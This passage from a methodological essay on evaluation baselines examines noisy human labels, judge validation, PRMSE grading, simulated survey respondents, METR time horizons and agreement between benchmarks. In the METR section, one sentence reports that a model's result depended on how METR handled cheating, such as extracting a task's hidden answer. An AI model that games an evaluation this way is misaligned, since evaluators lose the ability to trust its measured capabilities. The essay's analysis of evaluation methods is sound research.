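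This helps explain a warning that Chehbouni and colleagues take from Elangovan and colleagues. They say that a judge's correlation with people may look artificially inflated when the human labels are very uncertain, for instance because the task is subjective and poorly documented. Unrelated noise in the labels lowers the judge's correlation with people, as the attenuation formula shows, but it lowers the correlation between people faster, so the judge can look better by comparison.

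The three studies support the conclusion that each judge predicts an annotator's answers about as well as another annotator from the same group does. That may be enough for a researcher who would otherwise have hired one more annotator from that group. But it's poor evidence that the judge is accurate, especially when the annotators' kappa is below 0.4. Some of the annotators' disagreement may not be error, since an item can have more than one defensible rating.

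Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a stricter form of this comparison in 2025, the alternative annotator test, which requires at least three annotators. Researchers set aside each annotator in turn and measure how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. The judge wins a round if a significance test shows that it is not worse than the person by more than a chosen margin, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The judge passes if it wins at least half the rounds. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* used a rule of this form.

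The test is better than putting two kappas side by side because it compares the person and the judge with the same reference, and a lead of one item out of 30 would not be enough to pass. But the standard is still an individual annotator, so a judge that passes could be a good substitute for a mediocre rater.

None of these comparisons reliably detects a judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict. In the app-review study, one annotator marked 27% of the items as new categories, the other marked 11%, and GPT-4o marked 44%. GPT-4o's kappas with the two people were close to their kappa with each other, so it looks like a third annotator, even though it marked four times as many items as new as the stricter person did. Fereidouni and colleagues recognise this and use the novelty score only to rank methods. This works only if the judge is equally lenient towards every method. They say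 that it was, but 100 items is a small sample for checking this.

### When experts' agreement is below zero

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad expert ratings can be as a reference, although the study had no judge model to validate. The researchers asked AI systems to plan and carry out an analysis of public genetic data on lung cancer to predict which patients respond to immunotherapy. Some systems had access to a package of medical research skills made by the company that employs the researchers. Two experts, who didn't know which system had produced which output, rated the overall quality of 21 outputs on a scale from 1 to 7.

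The reliability of a single rating, estimated as an intraclass correlation (ICC), was −0.15. Roughly, the estimate is negative when two ratings of the same output differ more than ratings of different outputs do. Reliability itself can't be negative, so it was probably close to zero and the estimate fell below zero by chance in a small sample.

There may have been little difference between the outputs for anyone to find, so the experts were not necessarily incompetent. All the outputs answered the same prompt, and the average ratings were 5.50 with the skill package and 5.11 without it.

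Validating a judge against these ratings one output at a time would not make sense. If their reliability is zero, even a perfect judge has an expected correlation of zero with each expert, and correcting for noise would require dividing by zero.

The ratings are more useful for comparing the two groups. Yao and colleagues rightly treat the skill package's 0.39-point benefit as unconfirmed, since its 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.90. They also point out that the experts differed from each other by more than this, 0.67 points on average, but that comparison doesn't show whether the benefit is real. The 0.67 is a difference between two ratings of one output, while the benefit is a difference between averages over several outputs, where much of the noise cancels out. If the true benefit is 0.39 points, about 30 outputs per group, rated by the same two experts, would give an 80% chance of detecting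 it.

### Unbiased but noisy people, steady but biased metrics

Wei and Jia base their analysis of machine translation on this property of averages. Their human ratings came from WMT, an annual translation competition, where crowdworkers and researchers scored translations from 0 to 100. They define a translation system's true quality as the average score it would receive from infinitely many such ratings. The average of a finite number of ratings is then unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low in the long run, but it has a high variance because it depends on which sentences and raters are in the sample.

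Automatic metrics are less noisy than human ratings but more biased. BLEU, for example, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. It gives the same output the same score every time, and its averages change little from one set of sentences to another. But it can consistently score the worse of two systems higher, however much text is tested. If the bias and the human sample are both small, the metric may still identify the better system more often than human raters do.

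To separate these effects, Wei and Jia split the rate at which a metric and a human evaluation choose different winners into three parts:

observed disagreement = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

For a given pair of systems, noise is the chance that the human evaluation ranks the worse system higher. Bias is 0 if the metric usually ranks the better system higher and 1 if it usually ranks the worse one higher. Variance is the chance that the metric's ranking differs from its usual one on a different sample of sentences. This change causes an error if the usual ranking is right (c₁ = 1) and corrects one if it is wrong (c₁ = −1).

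The least obvious part is the multiplier c₀, which determines whether noise in the human evaluation raises a metric's apparent error, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the human evaluation picks the worse system 10% of the time. A metric that always picks the better system will disagree with it 10% of the time, so noise adds ten points to the metric's apparent error and c₀ is 1. A metric that always picks the worse system will disagree 90% of the time instead of 100%, so noise subtracts ten points and c₀ is −1. A metric that chooses at random will disagree 50% of the time regardless of the noise, so c₀ is 0.

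Averaged over the 1,324 pairs of translation systems, the results for four of the metrics were as follows, in percentage points.

| Metric | Observed disagreement | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| TER | 18.4 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 0.9 |

Even with noiseless human judgments and unlimited text to score, BERTScore would have picked the worse system in 8.6% of pairs. Noise also had little effect on the results for other metrics, or for summaries, where Wei and Jia compared 17 systems. There, ROUGE disagreed with experts on 29.6% of pairs, and noise made it look only 0.6 percentage points better than it was.

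The error rates of these older metrics don't carry over to current judge models, but a researcher could still apply the method to one. It requires enough human ratings to resample and a candidate that can score many outputs. Without such an analysis, noise in the human labels is only a possible explanation for a judge's poor result.

### What a metric is worth in human ratings

Wei and Jia also used the decomposition to express a metric's accuracy as a number of human ratings. BERTScore picked the better system about as often as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system. A laboratory that could collect only 200 would have done better with BERTScore, on average. WMT itself collected between about 1,300 and 5,600 ratings per system, and evaluations of that size picked the worse system in 4.7% of pairs, compared with 8.6% for BERTScore.

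More consistent raters would have reduced the number of ratings needed, but only by about half. Wei and Jia repeated the calculation for a "perfect annotator", who always gives a translation the average score that people would give it. BERTScore matched about 300 of this annotator's ratings. So roughly half of the variance in the human scores came from rater noise, and the rest from real differences between translations, since every system does better on some sentences than on others. Only rating more sentences can reduce the uncertainty from those differences.

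Distinguishing closely matched systems takes an impractical number of ratings. Detecting a difference of one point on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings from the perfect annotator, and the five best Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

Metrics reach statistical significance more easily than human ratings do. BERTScore showed a significant difference in over half of the system pairs for which the human ratings did not. Wei and Jia count this as an advantage, and it is one if the metric scores the better system higher. But significance only shows that the metric would probably rank the two systems the same way on new sentences. A metric with a consistent bias towards the worse system would reach significance just as easily.

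This analysis assumes that the human ratings are unbiased, as Wei and Jia state. They define true quality in a way that means crowdworkers can't be wrong on average. If crowdworkers regularly overlook a kind of mistranslation and a metric catches it, the difference counts as the metric's bias. This is a realistic worry, because professional linguists are more sensitive to linguistic detail, and earlier WMT data produced different rankings when raters judged grammar instead of meaning. Wei and Jia mention a study by Freitag and colleagues (2021) in which some metrics agreed with professional linguists better than crowdworkers did. If the linguists were the reference, the crowdworkers' ratings would count as biased. The finding that noise explained little of the metrics' error is still sound, but the crowdworkers' own systematic errors may account for some of the rest.

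### A second evaluation that sided with the metrics

In WMT's 2020 metrics competition, the human evaluation favoured one of two translation systems and most of the metrics favoured the other. A manual re-evaluation supported the metrics. Without it, the organisers could have counted the disagreement as another failure of the metrics.

Wei and Jia use the case to show how an unbiased human evaluation can still be wrong because it varies. Suppose that, for closely matched systems, a human evaluation picks the worse system 30% of the time and a metric does so 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Only the human evaluation is wrong in 24% of cases (0.3 × 0.8), and only the metric is wrong in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). When they disagree, the human evaluation is therefore the wrong one 63% of the time. For systems that are far apart, human evaluations are rarely wrong, so when the two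 disagree, the metric is usually wrong.

Agreement among several metrics would strengthen the case, but less than if they were independent. Most of them compare a translation with the same human-written version, so they can all be wrong at the same time.

The case alone can't show whether the first evaluation was noisy or systematically wrong. A different result from similar raters would suggest noise, but if the second group was more skilled, it may have noticed something the first group consistently missed. Rechecking human verdicts only when they differ from the metrics' results also tends to make the metrics look better than they are, because it can correct human errors that aren't in the metrics' results but never those that are.

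### Scoring a grader against estimated true scores

In education, researchers have a measure that allows for noise in the human marks directly. It is called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, used it to test four language models as graders of school work. With T as a response's true score and S as the grader's score, the formula is:

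PRMSE = 1 − E[(T − S)²] ÷ Var(T)

The E stands for an average over responses, so the numerator is the grader's average squared error. A perfect grader scores 1, one that gives every response the average true score scores 0, and a grader with a larger error than that scores below 0.

Nobody can observe T, but its variance and the grader's error can be estimated if at least a sample of the responses have two independent human marks. Both marks share the same true score, so any difference between them comes from the human markers' errors. Half the average squared difference estimates the error variance of one mark. With only one human mark per response, there's no way to tell how much of the difference between the grader and the human comes from each one's error.

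In the earlier essay example, the true variance is 16 and the rater error variance is 9. If an automated grader's average squared distance from single human marks is 13, then 9 of that is the rater's error and the other 4 is the grader's. The grader's PRMSE is therefore 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Treating the human marks as correct would have given 1 − 13/25, or 0.48. A second human rater with the same error variance would have a PRMSE of 1 − 9/16, or 0.44, so the grader is better than a second human rater.

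Unlike a correlation, PRMSE falls when a grader is consistently too generous. If the automated grader's marks were all two points too high, with no other error, its PRMSE would be 0.75.

Tian and colleagues graded 822 responses from the Massachusetts state tests in mathematics, science and English. Their results show that PRMSE and kappa can lead to different conclusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same weighted kappa in mathematics (0.832) and science (0.831), but its PRMSE was higher in science (0.855) than in mathematics (0.756). Yet its marks were further from the human marks in science, with a typical error of 0.78 points compared with 0.71 in mathematics. The higher PRMSE must therefore mean that either the true scores varied more in science or more of the disagreement was attributed to the human markers.

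PRMSE allows for noise in the human ratings, but a grader with large errors of its own still scores poorly on it. For the weakest graders, PRMSE was much lower than kappa. When GPT-5 Mini marked reading comprehension, its kappa was 0.564, which would count as moderate agreement, but its PRMSE was 0.295.

The weak point of PRMSE is its estimate of human error. In the essay example, if a small sample of double-marked essays had put the error variance at 11 instead of 9, the estimated true variance would have been 14 and the grader's estimated error 2. Its PRMSE would have risen from 0.75 to 0.86 with no change in its marks. Overestimating the noise in human ratings always makes the grader look more accurate, so a PRMSE needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in the estimate of human error.

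Tian and colleagues prefer PRMSE to kappa because it doesn't treat human scores as infallible. PRMSE allows for random errors in those scores, but if all the raters undervalue an unusual, correct proof, a grader that gives it full marks will still lose points.

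## Human consistency over time and human performance as references

When the aim is to predict one person's opinions, researchers can ask that person the same questions again later and use the agreement between the two sets of answers as a reference. A second rater can't provide this reference because nobody else holds exactly the same opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used repeated answers this way in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* to evaluate simulated survey respondents, which are language models that answer a questionnaire as a specific individual would.

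The researchers recruited 1,052 U.S. adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used American survey of attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For the 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about each person, withheld the person's answers to the target questions, and counted how often the model's answers matched the person's first set of answers.

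### Three ways to read the same score

The accuracies below cover 150 GSS questions. The last two columns follow from the first by arithmetic.

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | below zero |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
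| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The figure of "92% as consistent as the person" can be misleading, because giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of any individual, already scores 75% on the same scale. The 67% is a better measure of how well the simulation captures individuals, because it excludes the accuracy that comes from predicting what most people say. The choice of measure matters most for the demographic simulation, which scores 76% on the first and 5% on the second. Another of Park and colleagues' tests supports the lower figure. In a sample of 200 people, the demographic simulation's answers matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75%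 of the time, but matched the person's own answers only 61% of the time.

The 2024 version of the paper became known for a figure of 85%. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, still cites it as the share of participants' own consistency that the interview-based simulations reached. The revision, which uses a newer model, has a comparable figure of 87%. If predicting the most common answer was about as accurate in 2024 as it is now, 85% corresponds to only 41% of the gap between the accuracy of that method and retest agreement. The revised abstract reports the simulations' accuracies and the retest agreement separately, which is less catchy than a ratio but harder to misread.

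Even the 67% may be too high if the retest differences are noise, because the ceiling can be higher than retest agreement, just as it can be higher than agreement between raters. If each person's answers vary independently around fixed tendencies, a retest agreement of 79.5% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 79.5% to 89%. With a ceiling of 89%, the best prompted simulation would have covered 45% of the distance from the most common answer to the ceiling.

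A model that gets close to the retest figure may still be well below the ceiling. Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. On the 18 questions with unordered categories, it matched people's answers 85.7% of the time, and people matched their own answers on retest 86.0% of the time, but the ceiling for those questions could be as high as 93%. Across all 150 questions, the trained model reached 75.2%, which shows that the interviews and surveys contain enough information to reach at least that figure. Noise in people's answers therefore can't be the whole reason that the prompted simulation stopped at 72.8%. However, the trained model had the advantage of learning from hundreds of other people's answers to the target questions.

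Retest agreement also differed by 3.7 percentage points between the most and least consistent racial groups, and the interview simulation's accuracy differed by 3.6 points between racial groups. If the groups it predicts worst are also the ones whose answers change most, some of the simulation's apparent unfairness is noise in the reference. The similar size of the two gaps doesn't show whether these are the same groups, and dividing every group's score by one overall retest figure would hide the differences in their consistency.

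### Correlations before and after correction

Spearman's correction applies to correlations, not to percentages of matching answers, so Park and colleagues estimated a latent correlation for each question. They treated the answer options as intervals on a continuous scale of opinion and estimated how strongly the underlying opinions correlate.

| GSS questions | People with themselves, two weeks apart | Best prompted simulation, uncorrected | Corrected |
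|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered scale | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Yes/no | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

For the ordered questions, the correction is 0.64 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.99), where 0.99 is the correlation between two runs of the simulation. Almost all of the correction therefore comes from inconsistency in the people's answers. If the retest figure is a fair estimate of the noise, noise accounts for 0.10 of the 0.36 gap between the uncorrected value and a perfect correlation, and the simulation's own error accounts for the other 0.26.

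The simulation gave the same GSS answer 95% of the time when run twice on the same 200 people, while the people themselves repeated their answers 80% of the time. The higher consistency only means that the simulation repeats its mistakes, and is not a sign of quality.

The personality results depend heavily on which correlation is used. Park and colleagues' main measure correlates each person's scores on five traits with the simulated scores, then averages the correlations over people. On this measure the interview simulation reached 0.83, compared with 0.95 for people's own retest. A simulation can do well on this measure by reproducing the pattern of which traits most people score highly on. The demographic simulation reached 0.73 even though its average error was the same as if it had given everyone the sample's average scores. When the researchers instead calculated the correlation across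 people for one trait at a time, which measures how well the simulation ranks people on that trait, the interview simulation's correlation fell to 0.56, or 0.61 after correction, compared with 0.86 for retest.

In the economic games, people were very inconsistent. Within a single game, their choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44. This inconsistency accounts for little of the interview simulation's poor performance. The simulation's correlation with people's choices was 0.11, and correcting for the noise raised it only to 0.19.

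Averaging also makes people look more consistent. On single items of the personality questionnaire, the 200 people repeated their earlier answer only 58% of the time, but their trait scores, each of which combines several items, correlated at 0.88 over time. Measured consistency therefore depends on the unit of scoring, even within one questionnaire, and a simulation should be compared with the human figure for the same unit.

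### Noise or a changed mind

A person who supports a policy in June and opposes it two weeks later may have answered carelessly, lacked a settled view, or changed their mind. Only the first two are noise in the sense used here, but all three lower retest agreement by the same amount.

If every changed answer reflected a real change of opinion, the first set of answers would contain no noise. A perfect simulation of the person on that day could match all of them, and the correlation of 0.64 would need no correction. If every change were noise, the corrected correlation of 0.74 would be the right figure. The data are consistent with both possibilities, so anyone who quotes the corrected figure is also making a claim about how stable opinions are.

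Park and colleagues argue that two weeks is too short for many GSS attitudes to change. This is plausible for questions about religion or abortion, but less so for questions about confidence in the people running an institution that has just been in the news. Park and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study by Hout and Hastings, who estimated the reliability of GSS questions from panels that answered three times at two-year intervals. On 108 of the 131 shared questions, the two-week consistency was higher than the earlier reliability. Questions with low scores in one study also tended to have low scores in the other (a correlation of 0.68). This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from the questions themselves, though people may also change their minds more often on some topics than on others.

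A third wave of answers can separate noise from real change in opinion, because change accumulates across waves and noise doesn't. Suppose a question has a reliability of 0.8 and people's real opinions correlate at 0.9 from one wave to the next. Answers in neighbouring waves then correlate at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and answers in the first and third waves correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.648. Squaring 0.72 and dividing by 0.648 gives the reliability of 0.8. If there were only noise, all three correlations would be equal. Park and colleagues have only two waves, and a single correlation of 0.72 could come from many combinations of reliability and change.

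Two features of their design affect the retest figure in opposite directions. Two weeks is short enough for some people to remember an answer and repeat it, which makes them look more reliable than they are and the correction too small. But participants took the first survey after a two-hour conversation about their lives, and the second without one. An answer influenced by that conversation might change later even if the person was not careless and had not changed any lasting view. A simulation that reads the transcript could even predict the influenced answer and be scored as correct for something the person would not say again. Scoring the simulations against the second set of answers is a good check on this, and when Park and colleagues did so, the five types of simulation kept the same order.

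Whether a change of mind counts as error depends on what the simulation is for. A campaign predicting how people would vote tomorrow needs their current opinions, but a sociologist studying lasting attitudes can reasonably treat a two-week change as noise, whatever caused it.

### Human working time as a ruler

Human performance can also serve as the unit of measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends.

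According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gets these lengths by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples, of the times from successful attempts. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates or the time someone took while checking the task.

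Human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. In its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The update put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The previous interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the extra tasks made the result look much more precise.

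That interval covers uncertainty from the selection of tasks and from variation in the model's attempts, but not uncertainty in the human times. It shrank even as the share of long tasks with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%, so a reader who saw only the interval would wrongly conclude that the evidence had improved in every way.

### How noisy human times affect the horizon

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. With t as the human time for a task, h as the model's 50% horizon and β as the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is:

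chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated the noise in t by comparing different people's times on the same task and comparing estimates with times measured later. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily be a two-hour task. Timing more people reduces the noise, and under METR's noise model, the average of three successful times would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

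Noise in human times tends to flatten the curve, for much the same reason that it weakens a correlation. The model succeeds more often than expected on short tasks recorded as long, and fails more often than expected on long tasks recorded as short. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of two hours. If noise halves β to 0.5 without changing the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon drops to 30 minutes, even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

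Noise in the recorded times affects the 50% horizon in a different way, mainly for the strongest models. In any noisy set, the highest recorded times are probably overestimates, because an unusually high value is often partly due to chance. A model that solves a task recorded at 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours even if most experts would need 10. A weaker model's horizon lies in the middle of the range, with shorter tasks below it and longer tasks above, so the errors largely cancel.

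METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the human times, refitting the curve, and extrapolating the trend back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR's note shows that the method is shaky. When METR added roughly as much noise as the times already contain, the horizon sometimes did not move and sometimes more than doubled. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%. Overall, METR guesses that the noise correction would lower the horizons of leading models by around 30%, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizon.

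METR's March 2026 correction fixed a separate problem, a penalty on steep curves in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. This had raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. The January figure for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the fix. The results still contain noise from the human times, because changing the fitting code cannot supply the missing measurements.

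### Errors that more timing would not remove

METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts in their normal jobs, because the contractors lack the background a regular employee would have for each task. This is a systematic error if the horizon is supposed to describe such employees. If every time is double what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the growth rate is unaffected because the ratios between horizons stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the factor varied with task length. That is quite possible, since a newcomer's disadvantage may be larger on a three-day project than on a ten-minute fix.

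People's motivation also affects the results, much more under some definitions of a horizon than others. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* bases a model's horizon on the point where its success rate crosses that of people. The poster accepts in a comment that METR's contractors were not strongly motivated, and that if well-paid people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, with no change to the model. The two success curves are so close together that a modest shift in the human one moves the crossing point enormously. The poster adds that the projected date for reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

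### METR's latest figures

By spring 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to show where its ability ends, and that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found a source of uncertainty unrelated to human times, because its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, such as extracting a task's hidden answer.

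METR published a further update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new results and has an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and they concern tasks for which human times are hard to obtain, because timing three people on one week-long task takes three working weeks in total and succeeds only if they finish.

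### The average person and the best of a group

Even good data on human performance can yield very different baselines. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested people on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the average score was 60%, but every task was solved by at least two people, which suggests a standard of 100%. People use both standards when discussing the benchmark, so a model that scores 80% can be described as well above or well below human performance.

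The 100% is a group result that depends on how many people try each task, not a score that any individual achieved. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle, independently of the others. With three people per puzzle, at least two will solve it 65% of the time. With nine people, at least two will solve it 99.6% of the time, even though individual ability is the same. Requiring two solvers is a good way to show that a puzzle is solvable and not a fluke or a mistake in the answer key. When human results are used as a standard for a model, however, the group result should be compared with the result of several attempts by the model, and the average person's result with that of the model's average run.

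### What reports need to say about human baselines

Readers can see problems of this kind only if the report describes the human participants. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what AI companies should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has two levels for each item.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
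|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Their results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the test the model took |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

A company that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by an expert panel.

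Many of the requirements draw on K. Wei and colleagues' (2025) work on human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues cite it for the finding that samples are often small and therefore noisy. They take from it the remedy of choosing the number of people by a power calculation, which works out how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They also cite its criticism of reports that describe a model as "above human average" without defining which humans. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of good reporting, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so models that scored 55% and 70% would both fall inside that interval.

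In most research, a weak human baseline makes the model look better than it is. In tests for dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues point out that comparing the model with people who had too little time or no reason to try also makes it look more dangerous than it is.

STREAM covers chemistry and biology but says that much of it should carry over to other fields. METR would do well on several of the items, since it describes its contractors' backgrounds, instructions and working conditions in some detail. It would do worse on uncertainty, because its intervals leave out the noise in the human times. STREAM deals only with reporting, so an evaluator could earn full credit for a baseline of three people by disclosing everything about it.

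## Existing benchmarks and earlier models as references

Recruiting people for a baseline is expensive, so developers of a new benchmark often run the same AI models on it and on an established one, then check whether the models rank in the same order on both. For a shortened benchmark, the reference is usually the full version.

### What agreement between rankings shows

Kendall's tau is a common statistic for comparing how two benchmarks rank models. It is 1 if the benchmarks order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.8 means the benchmarks agree on 90% of pairs.

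*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 established benchmarks using 11 open-weight models. Each benchmark's average tau with the other four in its field was between 0.52 and 0.79, equivalent to agreeing on the order of 76% to 90% of pairs of models. AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from a mathematics competition, had the lowest average. A model that gets 30% of 30 questions right has a sampling error of about eight percentage points, so AIME may disagree with the others in its field mainly because it is short. AIME still came first on the paper's overall quality score, which combines tau with two other measures.

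They acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. Another of their measures avoids this by counting how often a larger model fails a question that a smaller model from the same family answers correctly. But this measure still relies on a reference, because it assumes that larger models are better.

Two benchmarks can agree closely without measuring the same thing. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. Model rankings on two reasoning benchmarks were often no more alike than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. A new reasoning benchmark could therefore agree with an established one only because some models are better at almost everything.

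By contrast, safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly with each other, so a new one that disagrees with an established one isn't necessarily worse. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A new bias test that agreed closely with BBQ accuracy might be measuring reasoning too.

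### Why the spread of models matters

Suppose a test has 400 questions and models get about 80% of them right. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points, so the error variance is 4. The test's reliability then depends on how much the models differ.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Agreement ceiling |
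|---|---|---|---|
| A wide mix | 15 points | 225 ÷ 229 = 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Leading models only | 2 points | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 | 0.71 |

A perfect new benchmark would correlate with this test at 0.99 across the wide mix of models but at only 0.71 among the leading models. A developer who reports the 0.99 shows that the new benchmark can tell strong models from weak ones, but its users rarely need to know that.

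The 0.50 somewhat understates reliability because the models all answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easier than the pool, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. Suppose two models' right and wrong answers correlate at 0.5 across questions. Half of the error variance is then shared, and only the other half affects the comparison. Reliability among the leading models rises to 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and the ceiling to 0.82. The size of this effect depends on the models, so evaluators need per-question results to calculate it.

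Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how the spread among systems affects benchmarks in which judge models score answers to open-ended requests. The study covered 42 systems, consisting of 14 models each run with three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in scores, and this fell to 2.8% when Anand kept only ten leading models. On Arena-Hard, the share fell proportionally less, from 19.2% to 15.7%. A single judge had a 45% to 49% chance of ranking two neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order.

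A wide spread can also make a ranking look robust. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the original and reworded questions. On every benchmark, tau between the original and reworded rankings was above 0.9, so more than 95% of pairs of models kept their order.

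But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about chance, to 87%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Most pairs of models were too far apart for rewording to reverse their order. The top five were within four points of each other, but they make up only 10 of the 561 pairs. If the order of those five had been reversed and nothing else had changed, tau would still have been 0.96.

The scores were less stable than the rankings. On MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse when the questions were reworded. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the original questions in training. The researchers haven't yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so the rewording may also have made some questions worse. Either way, a high tau, like a high correlation, can't show that a benchmark's scores are at the right level.

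### Shortened benchmarks share questions with their reference

Some of the agreement between a shortened benchmark and the full version comes from the questions they share. Suppose the leading models from the earlier example are ranked on 100 of the 400 questions, chosen at random. If the errors on different questions are independent, the short test has an error variance of 16 and a reliability of 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. Its expected correlation with a fresh 400-question test is √(0.20 × 0.50), or 0.32. Its expected correlation with the original 400 questions is 0.63, because a model's luck on the 100 questions also affects its score on the 400.

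The short test would be expected to correlate at 0.50 with the full one even if all the models were equally good and every difference in their scores were due to chance. In that case the expected correlation is the square root of the share of questions kept, so a test that keeps half of them would be expected to correlate at 0.71.

In Qian and colleagues' results, random selections of 35% of the questions had an average tau of 0.91 with the full benchmarks but only 0.59 with each other. Even the 0.59 is probably a little high, since two random selections of this size share about a third of their questions.

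Their own method selects questions that separate models well and on which larger models rarely lose to smaller ones. Its rankings reached a tau of 0.93 with those from the full benchmarks, hardly better than random selection, but were more stable from one sample to the next, at 0.69. Part of that gain is built in, because the method removes questions that disturb the expected order of the models used for selection. The researchers also tried the short version on three models not used in the selection. These moved by an average of one place in a ranking of 14, but three models are too few to be conclusive.

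A fairer check is to compare the short version with only the questions left out of it. This removes the chance error that comes from having questions in common, although any fault present throughout the benchmark will still affect both parts.

### Signal and noise during training

Developers also use benchmarks to predict how a large model will turn out before they pay to train it. They might train one small model on each of several datasets, see which scores best, and train the large model on that dataset. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks are dependable enough for this. They used two quantities:

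signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models trained with similar computing power

noise = standard deviation ÷ average of one model's scores at its last few checkpoints

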